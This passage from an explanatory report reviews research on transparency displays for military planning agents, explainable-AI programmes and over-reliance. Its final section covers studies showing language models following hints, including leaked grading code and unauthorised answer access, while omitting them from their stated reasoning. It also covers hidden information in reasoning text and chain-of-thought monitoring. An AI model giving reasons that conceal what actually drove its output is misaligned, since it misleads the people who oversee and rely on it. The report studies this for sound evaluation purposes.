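Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, counted both. Their experiment supported IMPACT, a Pentagon research project on helping one person manage many unmanned vehicles. College students directed the vehicles on missions for a simulated commander. For each mission, a simulated agent recommended Plan A and offered Plan B as a second choice. Plan A was wrong in three missions out of eight because the agent lacked outside information,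 such as an update to the commander's intent. The students received short intelligence messages and had to notice which ones mattered.

Every student did eight missions with each of three screens. The first showed only the basic plan. The second added the agent's reasons in a text box and in a wheel-shaped chart, whose wedges used size and colour to represent factors such as speed and sensor coverage. The third also showed uncertainty by making some wedges and vehicle icons see-through and adding a line of text, such as a warning that nobody knew how fog would affect speed.

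The table gives the results Bhaskara reports. The first row is calculated from the gains in the review, and the last column combines the two rates for five right and three wrong recommendations.

| Screen | Accepted Plan A when it was right | Rejected Plan A when it was wrong | Correct choices in eight missions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 76% | 55% | 5.5 |
| Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% | 6.4 |
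| Plan, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 6.9 |

A student who always chose Plan A would have been right five times in eight, so students with the basic screen did only slightly better. Showing reasons improved both rates. Showing uncertainty mostly helped students reject bad advice, without slowing them down or raising their workload. Students also trusted the agent's suggestions more with the third screen than with the first.

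Two features of the experiment made the students' job easier than a commander's. Bhaskara notes that the information explaining the recommendations was always accurate, even when a recommendation was wrong, so the results may not apply to a tool that gives plausible but false explanations. The students also always had a Plan B, whereas a brigade that rejects a tool's plan may have no alternative ready.

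It was also unclear which had helped on the third screen, the forecasts or the warnings about uncertainty. In *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (2020), Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues studied a similar task, in which people managed vehicles to defend a base. Stowers and colleagues moved the explanations to a panel below the map, with text and sliding bars, according to *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), a review of the SAT projects. One version of the screen gave the plan and reasons, a second added forecasts, and a third also added uncertainty. People made the best decisions with the third version. Their workload did not rise, but they took longer to decide.

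That version also came closest to showing a planning assumption. One message showed that the length of a search was uncertain and that the agent was assuming the missing man would be found quickly, which a staff officer could challenge. But Bhaskara reports that people rated this version the least usable of the three. An army that chose its displays based on officers' preferences might have rejected the one that helped most.

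### An hour-old report of fog

*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes the experiment in which showing a report's age did harm. Participants supervised a convoy of one manned and two unmanned vehicles while answering messages and watching for threats. An agent called RoboLeader sometimes recommended a new route. One group saw only the recommendation, and another also saw a reason, such as dense fog on the current route. A third group saw the recommendation, the reason and how long ago the report had come in, such as one hour.

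In the first of two experiments, participants had information about their current route but not the alternative. The group that saw only the reason accepted fewer bad recommendations than either of the other groups. Showing the time as well removed most of that benefit. According to Bhaskara's review, trust was highest in the group that saw the time and lowest in the group that saw only the reason, which was best at judging the advice.

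Wright and colleagues blame ambiguity. A participant who reads that a report of fog is an hour old has to guess whether the fog has lifted, and a busy person may find it easier to follow the agent. This matters for provenance records, which would show officers many dates. It is not a reason to hide the dates, since a ten-year-old record of a building's use is much less ambiguous than an hour-old report of fog. But a label such as "Survey predates the flood, inspect before use" would be clearer than a bare date, which leaves the officer to work out what it means. The convoy experiments did not test such wording.

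In the second experiment, participants had information about both routes. Seeing the agent's reasons now made little difference to how readily they accepted bad advice, but seeing the time still seemed to encourage them to accept it. Wright (2016), in *Transparency in human-agent teaming and its effect on complacent behavior*, compared the two experiments and found that people who knew more about the routes rejected the agent's recommendations more often, however much of its reasoning they saw. For the brigade at the river, a fresh drone picture of the forest track may help more than further explanation.

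In the second experiment, participants whose questionnaire answers suggested a tendency towards complacency did worse than the others when they saw the agent's reasons, but about as well when they didn't.

Forecasts can also worsen performance. In an earlier study by Wright and colleagues, which Bhaskara reviews, participants chose routes for a team of soldiers and a robot. Those who saw reasons used less fuel than those who saw only basic information, but those who saw both reasons and forecasts used more fuel than those who saw reasons alone. Battery use did not differ in this way.

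### Watching a robot in an infantry squad

The laboratory also tested displays for a robot that carries supplies for an infantry squad. In *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015) divided 45 students into three groups. The first saw the robot's status on a map, the second also saw areas that would help or hinder it, and the third saw all of this plus forecasts and uncertainty. The groups did not differ in situation awareness or workload. Trust rose during the experiment only in the second group, which saw status and reasons but not forecasts. Boyce and colleagues still concluded that such displays could improve situation awareness. With about 15 students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest improvement.

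Selkowitz and colleagues later tested a new display that used icons, and each participant tried all four versions. The researchers paused the simulation at intervals to ask what the robot was doing, why, and what would happen next. Participants understood the robot's reasons and predicted its future state better with forecasts and reasons on the screen than with reasons alone. Adding information about uncertainty brought no further benefit. Trust was highest with forecasts and fell slightly when uncertainty was added, but the fall was not statistically significant.

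The results may differ from IMPACT's because the tasks were different. The students in IMPACT had to accept or reject a plan, so a warning that fog might slow a vehicle gave them a reason to choose differently. Selkowitz's participants only monitored the robot, so they had no decision to make that a warning could change.

*Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency For Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) reported that people in the IMPACT and squad-robot studies consistently performed better as the agents became more transparent. That finding is too strong as a summary of all the laboratory's work, because it leaves out the convoy experiments and doesn't fit well with the results from Boyce and colleagues.

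### Later replications

Later experiments have mostly confirmed the value of showing reasons. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* describes a test in which people again chose between Plan A and Plan B for unmanned vehicles. The researchers consulted the Australian defence department on the design. They left out the plan-only screen because earlier studies had consistently found poor results with it.

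*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* found that a more transparent display helped people use advice more accurately and reach correct decisions faster, with less workload. Having the software describe itself as "somewhat" or "highly" confident did not improve accuracy. *Calibrating reliance on automated advice* (2025) found similar benefits from transparency, but feedback meant to calibrate people's trust did not make them more accurate.

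Gallitelli proposes attaching confidence estimates to plans, but the confidence labels failed, perhaps because words like "somewhat confident" give people nothing to check. Mercado's screen named what was uncertain, such as the effect of fog on speed, and a student could compare that with an intelligence message. The experiments differ in other ways, so this is only a plausible explanation, but it favours attaching uncertainty to particular facts.

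The benefit may also depend on how much work the software does. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* reports three experiments on running an industrial plant. Transparency helped in the first two, where automation controlled individual components. The third, which used an agent that carried out whole procedures, did not replicate the benefit. The pooled results of ten experiments on transparency also don't establish that it improves performance on average. The evidence is strongest for a short choice between comparable options, but a planning tool that writes orders for sixteen units gives its user much more to judge.

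### Ways of drawing uncertainty

People misread probabilities, especially very high and very low ones. Chen and colleagues give the example of a rise from 95% to 99%, which looks small even though the odds go from 19:1 to 99:1. They reviewed earlier research in their 2014 report and recommended ranges instead of single probabilities, pictures instead of numbers where possible, and special training for users.

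Displays can show uncertainty in several ways. In an air traffic control experiment by Bass and colleagues, colours and symbols marking the limits of uncertainty around an aircraft's speed and heading helped more than a single probability. Adding the projected path did not significantly improve accuracy. Rovira and colleagues coloured each source of information green, yellow or red according to its reliability, which could fall with age or bad weather. Under heavy workload, performance dropped less for people who had these colours than for people who did not. De Visser and colleagues suggested drawing wide margins around a route when its execution is uncertain.

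Some designs show too much at once. One icon combined five kinds of evidence about risk and trust. Chen and colleagues warned that users would struggle to remember all the combinations and that two icons could look almost identical but mean different things.

Shading has a similar problem, because designers use it in contradictory ways. Mercado and colleagues made an icon see-through to show uncertainty. Another approach in the 2014 report makes uncertain items more opaque, and a third uses opacity to show how well a vehicle suits a task. An officer who moved between these systems could read a faint boat as uncertain, certain or poorly suited to its task. An army would have to choose one meaning and use it on every screen.

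The wording of a forecast can also affect a commander's decision. Chen and colleagues recommend that military displays show the chance of success, because people faced with a likely loss tend to take bigger risks to avoid it. But "80% chance of holding" may reassure a commander who would have stopped at "one chance in five that the bridge breaks under a tank". A screen could show both the chance of success and the chance of failure.

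### A display for the river crossing

Suppose the tool has scored the two plans as before, with an 80% chance that the bridge holds and a 70% chance that the river stays low. The bend plan leads by 102 points to 98, so the tool recommends it.

This map shows the boats' route as a band 400 metres wide, rather than the line an ordinary map would show, because the current could carry the boats downstream. It gives the landing time of the last infantry as between 4:10 and 5:00. As Park and colleagues proposed, solid lines mark enemy units that a drone has seen and dashed lines mark estimated positions. Shading along the forest track shows how far the enemy's tank reserve could get in ninety minutes.

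A list of assumptions appears beside the map. Its last two columns show which plan would be better if the staff established that an assumption was true or false, along with both plans' average scores. The last row is based on the assumption that a faster reserve would lower each plan's score by 20 points.

| Assumption | Evidence | Better plan if true | Better plan if false |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge can carry a tank | Survey from before last spring's flood, so it needs a new inspection | Bridge (120 against 102) | Bend (102 against 10) |
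| The river will not rise overnight | Gauge reading from eight this evening, but rain is falling upstream | Bend (120 against 98) | Bridge (98 against 60) |
| The tank reserve needs at least ninety minutes | War game, but no drone has checked the track | Bend (102 against 98) | Bend (82 against 78) |

The display puts a red marker beside the river because the preferred plan depends on the river staying low. It also shows that the bridge plan becomes better once the chance of this drops below about 63%. A commander who thinks the forecast is ten points too optimistic should therefore prefer the bridge.

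The bridge gets no red marker because its collapse would only strengthen the case for the bend. But learning that the bridge will hold would also change the preferred plan. Suppose the staff has time for one check, which will give a definite answer. If engineers inspect the bridge, there is an 80% chance that the brigade can use the bridge plan for 120 points and a 20% chance that it keeps the bend plan for 102, an average of 116.4. Checking the river instead gives an average of 0.7 × 120 + 0.3 × 98 = 113.4. The engineers should therefore inspect the bridge, even though the red marker is beside the river.

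The display therefore needs a second marker, perhaps blue, for the check most likely to be useful. With only the red one, a staff might spend its one spare hour on the wrong question.

Both markers could still mislead, because the calculation treats the river and the bridge as unrelated. The rain that raises the river could also weaken the bridge. If high water cut the bridge's chance of holding below about 45%, the bend would remain the better plan even with the river up, and the red marker would be wrong. An engineer may know of this link even if the software leaves it out. The list should therefore let officers link two assumptions or add a missing one, and then recalculate the scores.

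### Which parts have been tested

The experiments support some parts of this display better than others.

| Part of the display | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Reasons beside the plan | Helped people judge advice in the experiment by Mercado and colleagues and in later tests, with mixed results in the convoy experiments |
| A named uncertainty and the assumption made about it | Part of the most effective screen in the second IMPACT experiment, but not tested separately from the rest of that screen |
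| Colours for the reliability of sources | Helped under heavy workload in the study by Rovira and colleagues |
| Bands in place of lines | Marking the limits of uncertainty helped in air traffic control, but bands for boats or ground units are only a proposal |
| The age of the evidence | A bare time encouraged people to accept bad advice in the study by Wright and colleagues, and adding what the age means is only a proposal |
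| A full list of assumptions with evidence | Only a proposal |
| Markers for failures and useful checks | Only a proposal |

Even the parts that have been tested need another trial with a military staff, because the IMPACT participants were students choosing between plans for a few vehicles. An experiment with planted faults, which would suit the DASH sprints, could test the list and markers by showing them to only half the officers.

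### The commander's screen and the analyst's

In the IMPACT experiments, one person both weighed the evidence and made the decision. A headquarters divides those jobs between analysts and commanders, but the SAT studies did not compare an analyst's display with a commander's.

A commander has to choose a plan and decide what the staff should check while there is still time. The commander's screen could show the two best plans, the range of outcomes for each, the marked assumptions and the latest time new information can change the decision. For example, if the boats must be loaded by two o'clock, an engineer's report at three comes too late.

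In the experiment by Mercado and colleagues, reasons alone raised the rejection of bad plans from about 55% to 67%. This supports showing reasons even to somebody in a hurry, for whom levels 1 and 3 have been suggested as enough. One sentence explaining why the tool recommends the bend would take a few seconds to read. If the commander asks why the tool did not recommend the bridge, the screen could show the age of the survey.

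An intelligence analyst or engineer needs the material behind that sentence, including the survey, the gauge readings, the weight the tool gave each factor and earlier versions of the plan. They also need to be able to change it. In an example from the 2018 review of the SAT projects, an agent plans around three constraints, but its user knows from an intelligence report that one of them no longer matters. The user can tell the agent to ignore that constraint only if the screen shows that the agent was using it.

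Hiding these details in a menu would save space, but Chen and colleagues warn that users then have to remember the figures after the menu closes. A second screen that stays open would avoid this. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* examines whether users should choose how much they see. That could suit a staff whose members have different jobs, but a tired officer might switch off the most important warning. The marked assumptions should therefore stay on the commander's screen whatever else the user hides.

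The two screens also have to stay connected. If an engineer reports at midnight that the bridge is sound, the commander should see that the tool now recommends the bridge and that the engineer's report caused the change.

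## DARPA's explanation programme and the after-action review

When a planning tool switches from the bend to the bridge, staff may ask why it did not choose another plan altogether. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the Pentagon, wanted AI systems to answer six questions, including "Why not something else?" *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2017), a briefing on the agency's programme of that name, also lists among the questions when the system fails and how a user can correct an error.

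### What the programme built

DARPA planned the programme in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021. The most accurate models, such as deep neural networks, were often the hardest to explain, while easier-to-read models such as decision trees were often less accurate. The agency wanted accurate models that analysts and operators could understand well enough to know when to rely on them. Eleven teams built systems, a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory led the evaluation.

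*Explainable AI (XAI)*, a presentation by Turek, the programme's second manager, describes three strategies open to the teams. They could train models with a structure people can read, alter neural networks to learn more explainable features, or experiment on a finished model from outside and build a simpler approximation of it.

Some of the results were tools for engineers. A team at the University of California, Berkeley, compared the evidence an image classifier was using with the evidence it had used in training, and raised its accuracy on pictures of aircraft from 87.5% to 88.9%. Carnegie Mellon University built a tool that helps people find hidden triggers that attackers have planted in a model. Rutgers University and GE Healthcare worked on a tool for doctors that explained a diagnosis of collapsed lung by showing similar scans. In a user study, radiologists had learned how the tool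 behaved, but they predicted its answer better than they predicted the patient's condition, which is a different skill.

About 12,700 people took part in the programme's user studies, most of them online and unsupervised. Turek reports that users preferred systems that explained their decisions, but that explanations improved performance only when tasks were hard enough, and that the effort of interpreting them could make performance worse. Explanations helped more when the AI was wrong. Letting users give the system advice raised their trust much more than explanations alone did. Gallitelli's demand that commanders be able to enter corrections is consistent with this finding, although users who trust a system more are not necessarily better at judging when to rely on it.

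When the programme ended, its managers concluded that no single kind of explanation suits everyone and that researchers still needed better ways to measure whether an explanation works. The psychology team had hoped to build a computational model of explanation but produced only descriptive ones. The managers were more encouraged that training a system to produce explanations had sometimes improved its accuracy.

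### Three ways to explain a crossing

Feature importance shows how much each input contributed to an output. Suppose a tool scores each crossing site. Engineers could change one input at a time, such as the bridge's load limit or the river's height, and record how much the score changes. A bar chart of the results would show the staff which facts to check first.

The chart can mislead when the effect of one input depends on another. Suppose the tool rejects the bend if the river is high or if the brigade has too few rafts, and tonight both are true. Lowering the river alone doesn't change the answer, and neither does adding rafts alone. A method that changes one input at a time would give both an importance of zero, although they are the only reasons for the rejection. More elaborate methods change several inputs at once, which takes more computing.

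A surrogate is a simple model that imitates a complicated one. Engineers might run the planning tool on 1,000 variations of the crossing and fit a short rule to its answers, such as "choose the bridge if it can carry 60 tonnes and the enemy's reserve needs more than two hours". An officer can read and question that rule. But suppose it matches the tool in 940 of the 1,000 cases, and 20 of the 60 mismatches are among the 50 cases most like tonight's. The rule is then 94% accurate overall but mispredicts the tool in 40% of the cases that matter most to the commander. Engineers can instead fit a local surrogate, using only cases close to tonight's, but it won't describe how the tool behaves in other cases.

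A contrastive explanation answers the question "why this plan and not that one?" In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) showed 15 participants plans from three scenarios and collected 168 questions, about 90% of which were contrastive. Participants most often asked why the plan included a particular action.

The alternative in a "why" question needs to be explicit. Krarup and colleagues retell the story of the bank robber Willie Sutton, who was asked why he robbed banks and replied, "Because that's where the money is." He explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the questioner may have wanted to know why he robbed anything. "Why are we crossing at the bridge?" is just as ambiguous, since the alternative could be crossing at the bend or waiting a day.

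Their method has four steps. The user asks a question, the software turns it into a constraint, it adds the constraint to the planning problem, and the planner solves the problem again. Suppose the tool minimises the time the crossing takes, and its plan needs 190 minutes. The commander asks why the tanks use the bridge and not rafts. The software forbids the tanks to use the bridge, and the planner's new solution takes 265 minutes. *Towards Explainable AI Planning as a Service* (2019) sets out a comparison with four parts, which for the crossing might look like this:

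| Part of the comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Actions that stay the same | Infantry crosses at the bend, mortars fire on the far bank |
| Actions removed | Tanks drive over the bridge |
| Actions added | Engineers assemble rafts, rafts ferry the tanks |
| Difference in cost | 265 − 190 = 75 minutes |

The commander now knows that avoiding the bridge adds 75 minutes. If the brigade starts at one o'clock and has to finish by six, it has 300 minutes, so both plans are fast enough. The commander may well give up 75 spare minutes to avoid relying on an old survey of the bridge. The commander keeps adding constraints through further questions until he or she accepts a plan or decides that the staff's own is better.

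The comparison can also expose a poor search. Every plan that obeys the extra constraint was also available in the first search, so the best plan with the constraint can't be faster than the best plan without it. If the raft plan came out at 170 minutes, the planner had missed a faster plan in its first search. An officer could spot this without knowing how the planner works.

Like COA-GPT's simulated scores, the comparison is much less useful for exposing factual errors, because Krarup and colleagues assume that the user and the planner largely agree about the starting situation and the goal. The comparison also works only if the software can represent the user's question.

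A search may also find no plan at all. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (Sarwar, 2025), a thesis on problems that mix separate decisions with continuous change, points out that it may then be unclear whether no plan exists or the planner failed to find one. Sarwar proposes a way to prove, within set limits, that no plan exists. Without such a proof, the message "no plan found without the bridge" could persuade a commander that the bridge is the only choice when it isn't.

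### Reviewing an agent one decision at a time

The US Army devised the after-action review for training soldiers. A facilitator helps the unit compare what was supposed to happen with what did happen, work out why they differed, and record what to do next time. A team at Oregon State University, with DARPA funding, adapted the review for assessing AI. In *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)*, Dodge, Khanna and colleagues worried that people without a set procedure would assess the same agent in very different ways. They first examined the adapted review in two qualitative studies.

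The routine has seven steps. A facilitator defines the setting and explains the agent's objective. For each of the agent's decisions, the facilitator reviews what was supposed to happen. An assessor then identifies what did happen, suggests why, and writes down what they learned about the agent. After the last decision, the assessor draws an overall lesson.

Khanna, Dodge and colleagues tested the routine in a controlled experiment (*Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, 2022). The 65 participants had experience with strategy games but had never taken a course in AI. They watched an agent lose a simplified StarCraft II game, in which two sides send troops along two lanes to attack each other's bases. The replay paused at two decisions, and participants had 10 to 40 minutes to look for faults in each.

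Everyone saw the same explanation, which was part of the agent's own search. It showed five of the moves the agent had considered, the enemy's expected replies, the situations the agent predicted would follow, and its estimated chance of winning. The two decisions contained ten known faults in total. One fault was a prediction that the enemy would produce two units of a certain type in the next round, although the enemy's only building for producing them could make just one per round.

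The 33 people who used the review routine answered questions about what the agent had done, why, and what they would change. They had to finish one row of the explanation before starting another, and could label the problems they found. The other 32 could search however they liked.

| Average per participant | With the routine | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Share of the ten known faults found, with partial credit | 23% | 8% |
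| Correct findings as a share of reports | 18% | 12% |

Khanna and colleagues say that people using the routine were almost six times as likely to find any particular fault. That figure is an average odds ratio, which overstates the difference when read as a ratio of probabilities. The shares in the table differ by a factor of about three.

That is still a large gain from a change in procedure, but people using the routine also spent longer on each decision, which may explain some of it. The experiment can't separate the effects of the questions, the fixed order and the labels. The researchers had also made some faults more obvious and removed parts of the explanation unrelated to them. Even with this help, people using the routine missed more than three quarters of the faults, so a headquarters could not rely on one such review to clear a plan.

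Participants whose labels referred to counting, the rules of the game or the agent's predictions tended to score higher, which suggests that successful participants relied on these. One participant noted that the agent's numbers added up to nine marines while the game showed six, an error that someone who knows the game can spot without understanding neural networks.

A brigade's staff could use the same routine on a simulated crossing. They would pause it at ten past three, when the boats leave, and compare the tool's prediction for half past three with what is possible. If nine tanks have crossed and the tool predicts twelve on the far bank, something is wrong. COA-GPT's output would be of little use for this check because it doesn't include predictions for each stage of the battle.

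The Oregon State tool is now in XAITK, DARPA's public collection of explanation software. XAITK's *After Action Review for AI (AARfAI)* describes using it to find the decision that lost a game and to find faulty reasoning from summaries of the whole game. Charles River Analytics, another contractor on the DARPA programme, later worked on RELAX, a project to explain agents that learn by trial and error. *Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (2025) proposes an "After-Action Explanation" to help people and AI agents on the same team understand each other. It argues that most explanation methods lack an interface that lets users build an overall picture of how an agent decides.

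### When explanations make people agree

The Oregon State participants' only task was to find faults. An officer who uses advice to make a decision has less reason to look for them, and experiments on such decisions have had less encouraging results.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, ran studies with 1,626 people recruited online. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school entrance test. The AI was about as accurate as the participants, so each could in principle correct the other. Some participants saw the AI's answer with a percentage for its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation was usually a set of words highlighted by a local surrogate.

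On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were right 89% of the time, and adding an explanation made no significant difference (88%). Explanations made people more likely to agree with the AI, which tended to make them more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy even when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that its mistakes there were obvious enough to make people wary.

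The confidence figure was hard to improve on because it already indicated where the AI was likely to be wrong. Of the AI's eight mistakes in each set of 50 reviews, seven fell among the 25 reviews where it was least confident. The researchers had also adjusted the figure to match how often the AI was right. Developers of planning tools rarely have enough clear outcomes to do the same.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, varied when people saw an AI's advice. Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar one that had fewer. Some saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to either decide first, with the chance to revise their answer after seeing the suggestion, click a button to see it, or wait 30 seconds for it.

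Taken together, these three obstacles led people to follow wrong advice significantly less often than when they saw the explanation immediately. They didn't eliminate the problem, and people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. People who enjoy mental effort benefited more than those who don't. The West Point cadets had all answered before they saw any advice, so that experiment can't show whether deciding first protected them.

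To decide first, a headquarters would have to sketch its own plan before opening the tool's. That would use up much of the time the tool was meant to save, and tired officers would be tempted to sketch something worthless just to see the tool's plan. It may be more practical to ask the staff for one decision in advance, such as which crossing site they would choose and why.

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (2020), participants preferred and trusted deductive explanations, which are based on rules, but noticed the AI's errors more often with inductive ones, which are based on examples. Preference was also a poor guide in the second IMPACT experiment.

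### What the newer reviews add

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled the results of 27 articles. People who received an AI's answer with an explanation performed 0.52 standard deviations better than people with no help, but only 0.09 better than people who received the answer alone. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with an explanation would beat about 54% of those given only the answer, compared with 50% if explanations had no benefit.

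Even that may be too high, because the gain was 0.05 and not statistically significant in the studies with the lowest risk of bias, compared with 0.28 in those with the highest. The type of explanation made no significant difference. Haag covered only tasks where people choose between fixed answers, so the result doesn't rule out a larger benefit for plans, which have many parts people can inspect separately.

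Researchers have also tested few explanations that users can question. In *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, a survey of 100 user studies, Zhang, An and colleagues (2025) note that static explanations still predominate, though interest in interactive ones is growing. The pooled results therefore provide little evidence about interactive explanations, such as when a commander asks a planner to solve the problem again without the bridge.

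### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

One hypothesis that could account for much of this mixed record is that an explanation reduces reliance on wrong advice when it makes errors quicker to verify. Suppose one in ten of a tool's timings is wrong, and acting on a wrong one delays the brigade by an hour. Checking a timing then saves an average of 0.1 × 60 = 6 minutes, assuming the check always finds the error. An explanation that cuts the check from 20 minutes to 4 makes it worth doing, but if the check still takes 12 minutes, a busy officer will skip it. If the check took only 3 minutes without an explanation, the officer would have done it anyway.

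When lives are at stake, almost every check is worth the time, so the number of officers limits how many checks they can make. In nine hours, one officer could make 27 checks of 20 minutes each or 135 checks of 4 minutes each.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) supports the hypothesis. Participants solved mazes with an AI that was wrong in 6 of 30 test questions. Explanations reduced over-reliance in hard mazes but made no difference in easy and medium ones. This fits the hypothesis because an explanation can save a lot of work in a hard maze, whereas a person can quickly solve an easy one without help. Turek likewise found that explanations help only when a task is difficult.

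Explanations don't always help with hard tasks, though. People working alone got only about two thirds of the law school questions that Bansal and colleagues used right, yet explanations brought no significant improvement. Neither these explanations nor the ones for the reviews saved much work in checking the answer. Each law school explanation was a short argument for an answer, and judging whether it was sound meant working through much of the question again. With the reviews, a participant who saw the positive words highlighted still had to read the rest to find out whether the writer changed their mind at the end.

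Other results show that quick checks don't help if people don't make them. Participants in the meal experiment could see which ingredients the AI had recognised and compare them with the picture in a few seconds, yet they followed wrong suggestions. In the strategy game, both groups could compare the agent's predictions with the rules, but the group without the review routine found only 8% of the faults. Explanations therefore have to come with a procedure that makes somebody use them.

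The check also has to use evidence from outside the explanation. If the tool's stated reason for choosing a bridge is its seventy-tonne load limit, an engineer can inspect the bridge, whereas the staff can only agree or disagree with a reason such as "it offers the best tempo".

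## Do a language model's stated reasons match what drove its advice?

A language model can write "it offers the best tempo" about almost any plan. If an officer asks it to defend a crossing site, it can write a paragraph on speed for the bridge or an equally fluent one on surprise for the bend. It learned to write such paragraphs from examples of people giving reasons, and little in that training makes the stated reasons match the computation that picked the site.

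Researchers often treat a model's written reasoning as an explanation anyway. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) looked at a year of papers in which models wrote out their reasoning. Of the 27 papers on autonomous systems, 17 presented that reasoning as a way to interpret the model.

### How written reasoning can mislead

Many current models write a chain of thought, which is a passage of reasoning that comes before the final answer. Each new word depends on the words before it, so this passage can influence the plan. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe three ways in which it can still be unfaithful:

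- The model's computation may settle on the bridge as soon as it has processed the brief, so that the text only builds a case for it.
- The model may need to generate the text, because every extra word allows more computation, while the words don't describe that computation.
- The text may carry information in its word choice or word order that no ordinary reader would notice.

Each fault needs its own test. Researchers look for the first by adding a cue to the question and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. For the second, they alter the reasoning and see whether the answers get worse, and for the third they reword it without changing its meaning. Davies and Bearman found that none of the three leading American developers publishes a full set of such tests.

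A commander may never see the model's chain of thought. According to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, the newest Claude, GPT and Gemini models give outside users only a summary of it. The final answer is even less informative. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, searched by keyword for mentions of a cue that had influenced the model and found them in about 87.5% of the reasoning passages but only 28.6% of the final answers. The overview that COA-GPT attaches to each plan is part of its answer, so it may also omit what influenced the plan.

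### Adding a cue and looking for it in the reasons

To run the cue test, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a different option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the change, and a faithful explanation should mention it. A headquarters could run the same test by adding the sentence "The division commander favours the bridge" to its brief. If the model's plans then switch from the bend to the bridge, but its stated reasons mention only speed, they omit the commander's preference, which probably caused the switch.

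Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* used six kinds of hint: an opinion from the user or an expert, an earlier answer attributed to the model, a visual mark beside the chosen option in a set of examples, an answer hidden in the question's metadata, leaked grading code, and a note that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer.

Young reports that when a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. The explanations that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so a commander shouldn't take a long explanation as a sign that it gives the model's real reasons. In another part of the study, training led models to exploit hints more often, and they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

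Young repeated the test on 12 models whose parameters anyone can download, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. The rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. By type of cue, they were lowest for the model's own supposed earlier answer (35.5%) and the user's opinion (53.9%). Both results should worry headquarters staff, because their prompts are likely to include yesterday's draft and the commander's known preference.

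In 2026 Redwood Research tried the hints on thirty models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. Anthropic had written in several safety reports that its newer models hardly used such hints, which made the test uninformative. Redwood found that newer models still used the hints, though less often than older models and less often when the hint was wrong. The GPT-5.6 models were among the most likely to follow a wrong hint and rarely mentioned it, although the researchers could see only summaries of their reasoning.

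All thirty models disclosed wrong hints in their reasoning more often than correct ones. The median gap was 34 percentage points when Redwood counted only reasoning that both mentioned the hint and relied on it, and about 21 points when a mention was enough. Part of the 34-point gap came from questions that models could answer correctly on another try without a hint. When Redwood removed those questions, the gap fell to 19 points.

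The exact percentages deserve little weight because they depend heavily on how researchers grade the reasoning. Redwood could not reproduce the 39% for DeepSeek-R1 with a recent model as the grader, which rated the reasoning far more faithful. With an older grader, the same transcripts gave a figure close to the original. Young had earlier applied three grading methods to the same 10,276 cases and got overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A more reliable result is that all these studies, whatever their grader, found cases where a hint changed the answer but the stated reasons didn't mention it.

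*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that such an omission may show only that the explanation is incomplete, since a short text can't describe most of what happens in a large network. That is a fair objection to the word "unfaithful", but it doesn't help a commander much. Someone who reads a paragraph justifying a plan by its speed would still want to know that the tool recommended a different plan before the brief mentioned the division commander's preference.

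### When the model has to write its reasoning down

*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*, published in August 2025 by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, gives a more optimistic reply. It compares the chain of thought to scratch paper. A model needs no scratch paper to follow a hint that reads "the answer is A", so it is unsurprising if the text doesn't mention the hint. But if a hint takes several steps to work out, the model has to do that working somewhere.

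METR therefore wrote harder clues, such as a sum buried in a piece of code, and attached them to mathematics problems that the models could not solve unaided. It examined 21,272 runs in which the models could not have used the clue without writing out steps. Only three runs plausibly both omitted those steps and failed to mention the clue. A second model, given the problem and the reasoning but not the clue, detected the use of clues 99.3% of the time and correctly cleared 96.2% of the runs that had no clue.

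METR's lenient standard counted reasoning as faithful if the steps were visible, even if the model gave a false source for them, such as a dream. This matters to a staff because a planning tool could pass by showing correct arithmetic on a bridge's load limit while misstating where the limit came from. When METR required the text to mention the clue, the models were not reliably faithful even with hard clues.

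In *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, Dhoot found a similar pattern across 11 models. All of them followed simple hints without mentioning them, at rates 3 to 38 percentage points above the no-hint baseline. When the hints required calculation, the rate fell to near that baseline. Most models had to write out their working to multiply two large numbers, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could multiply them without doing so.

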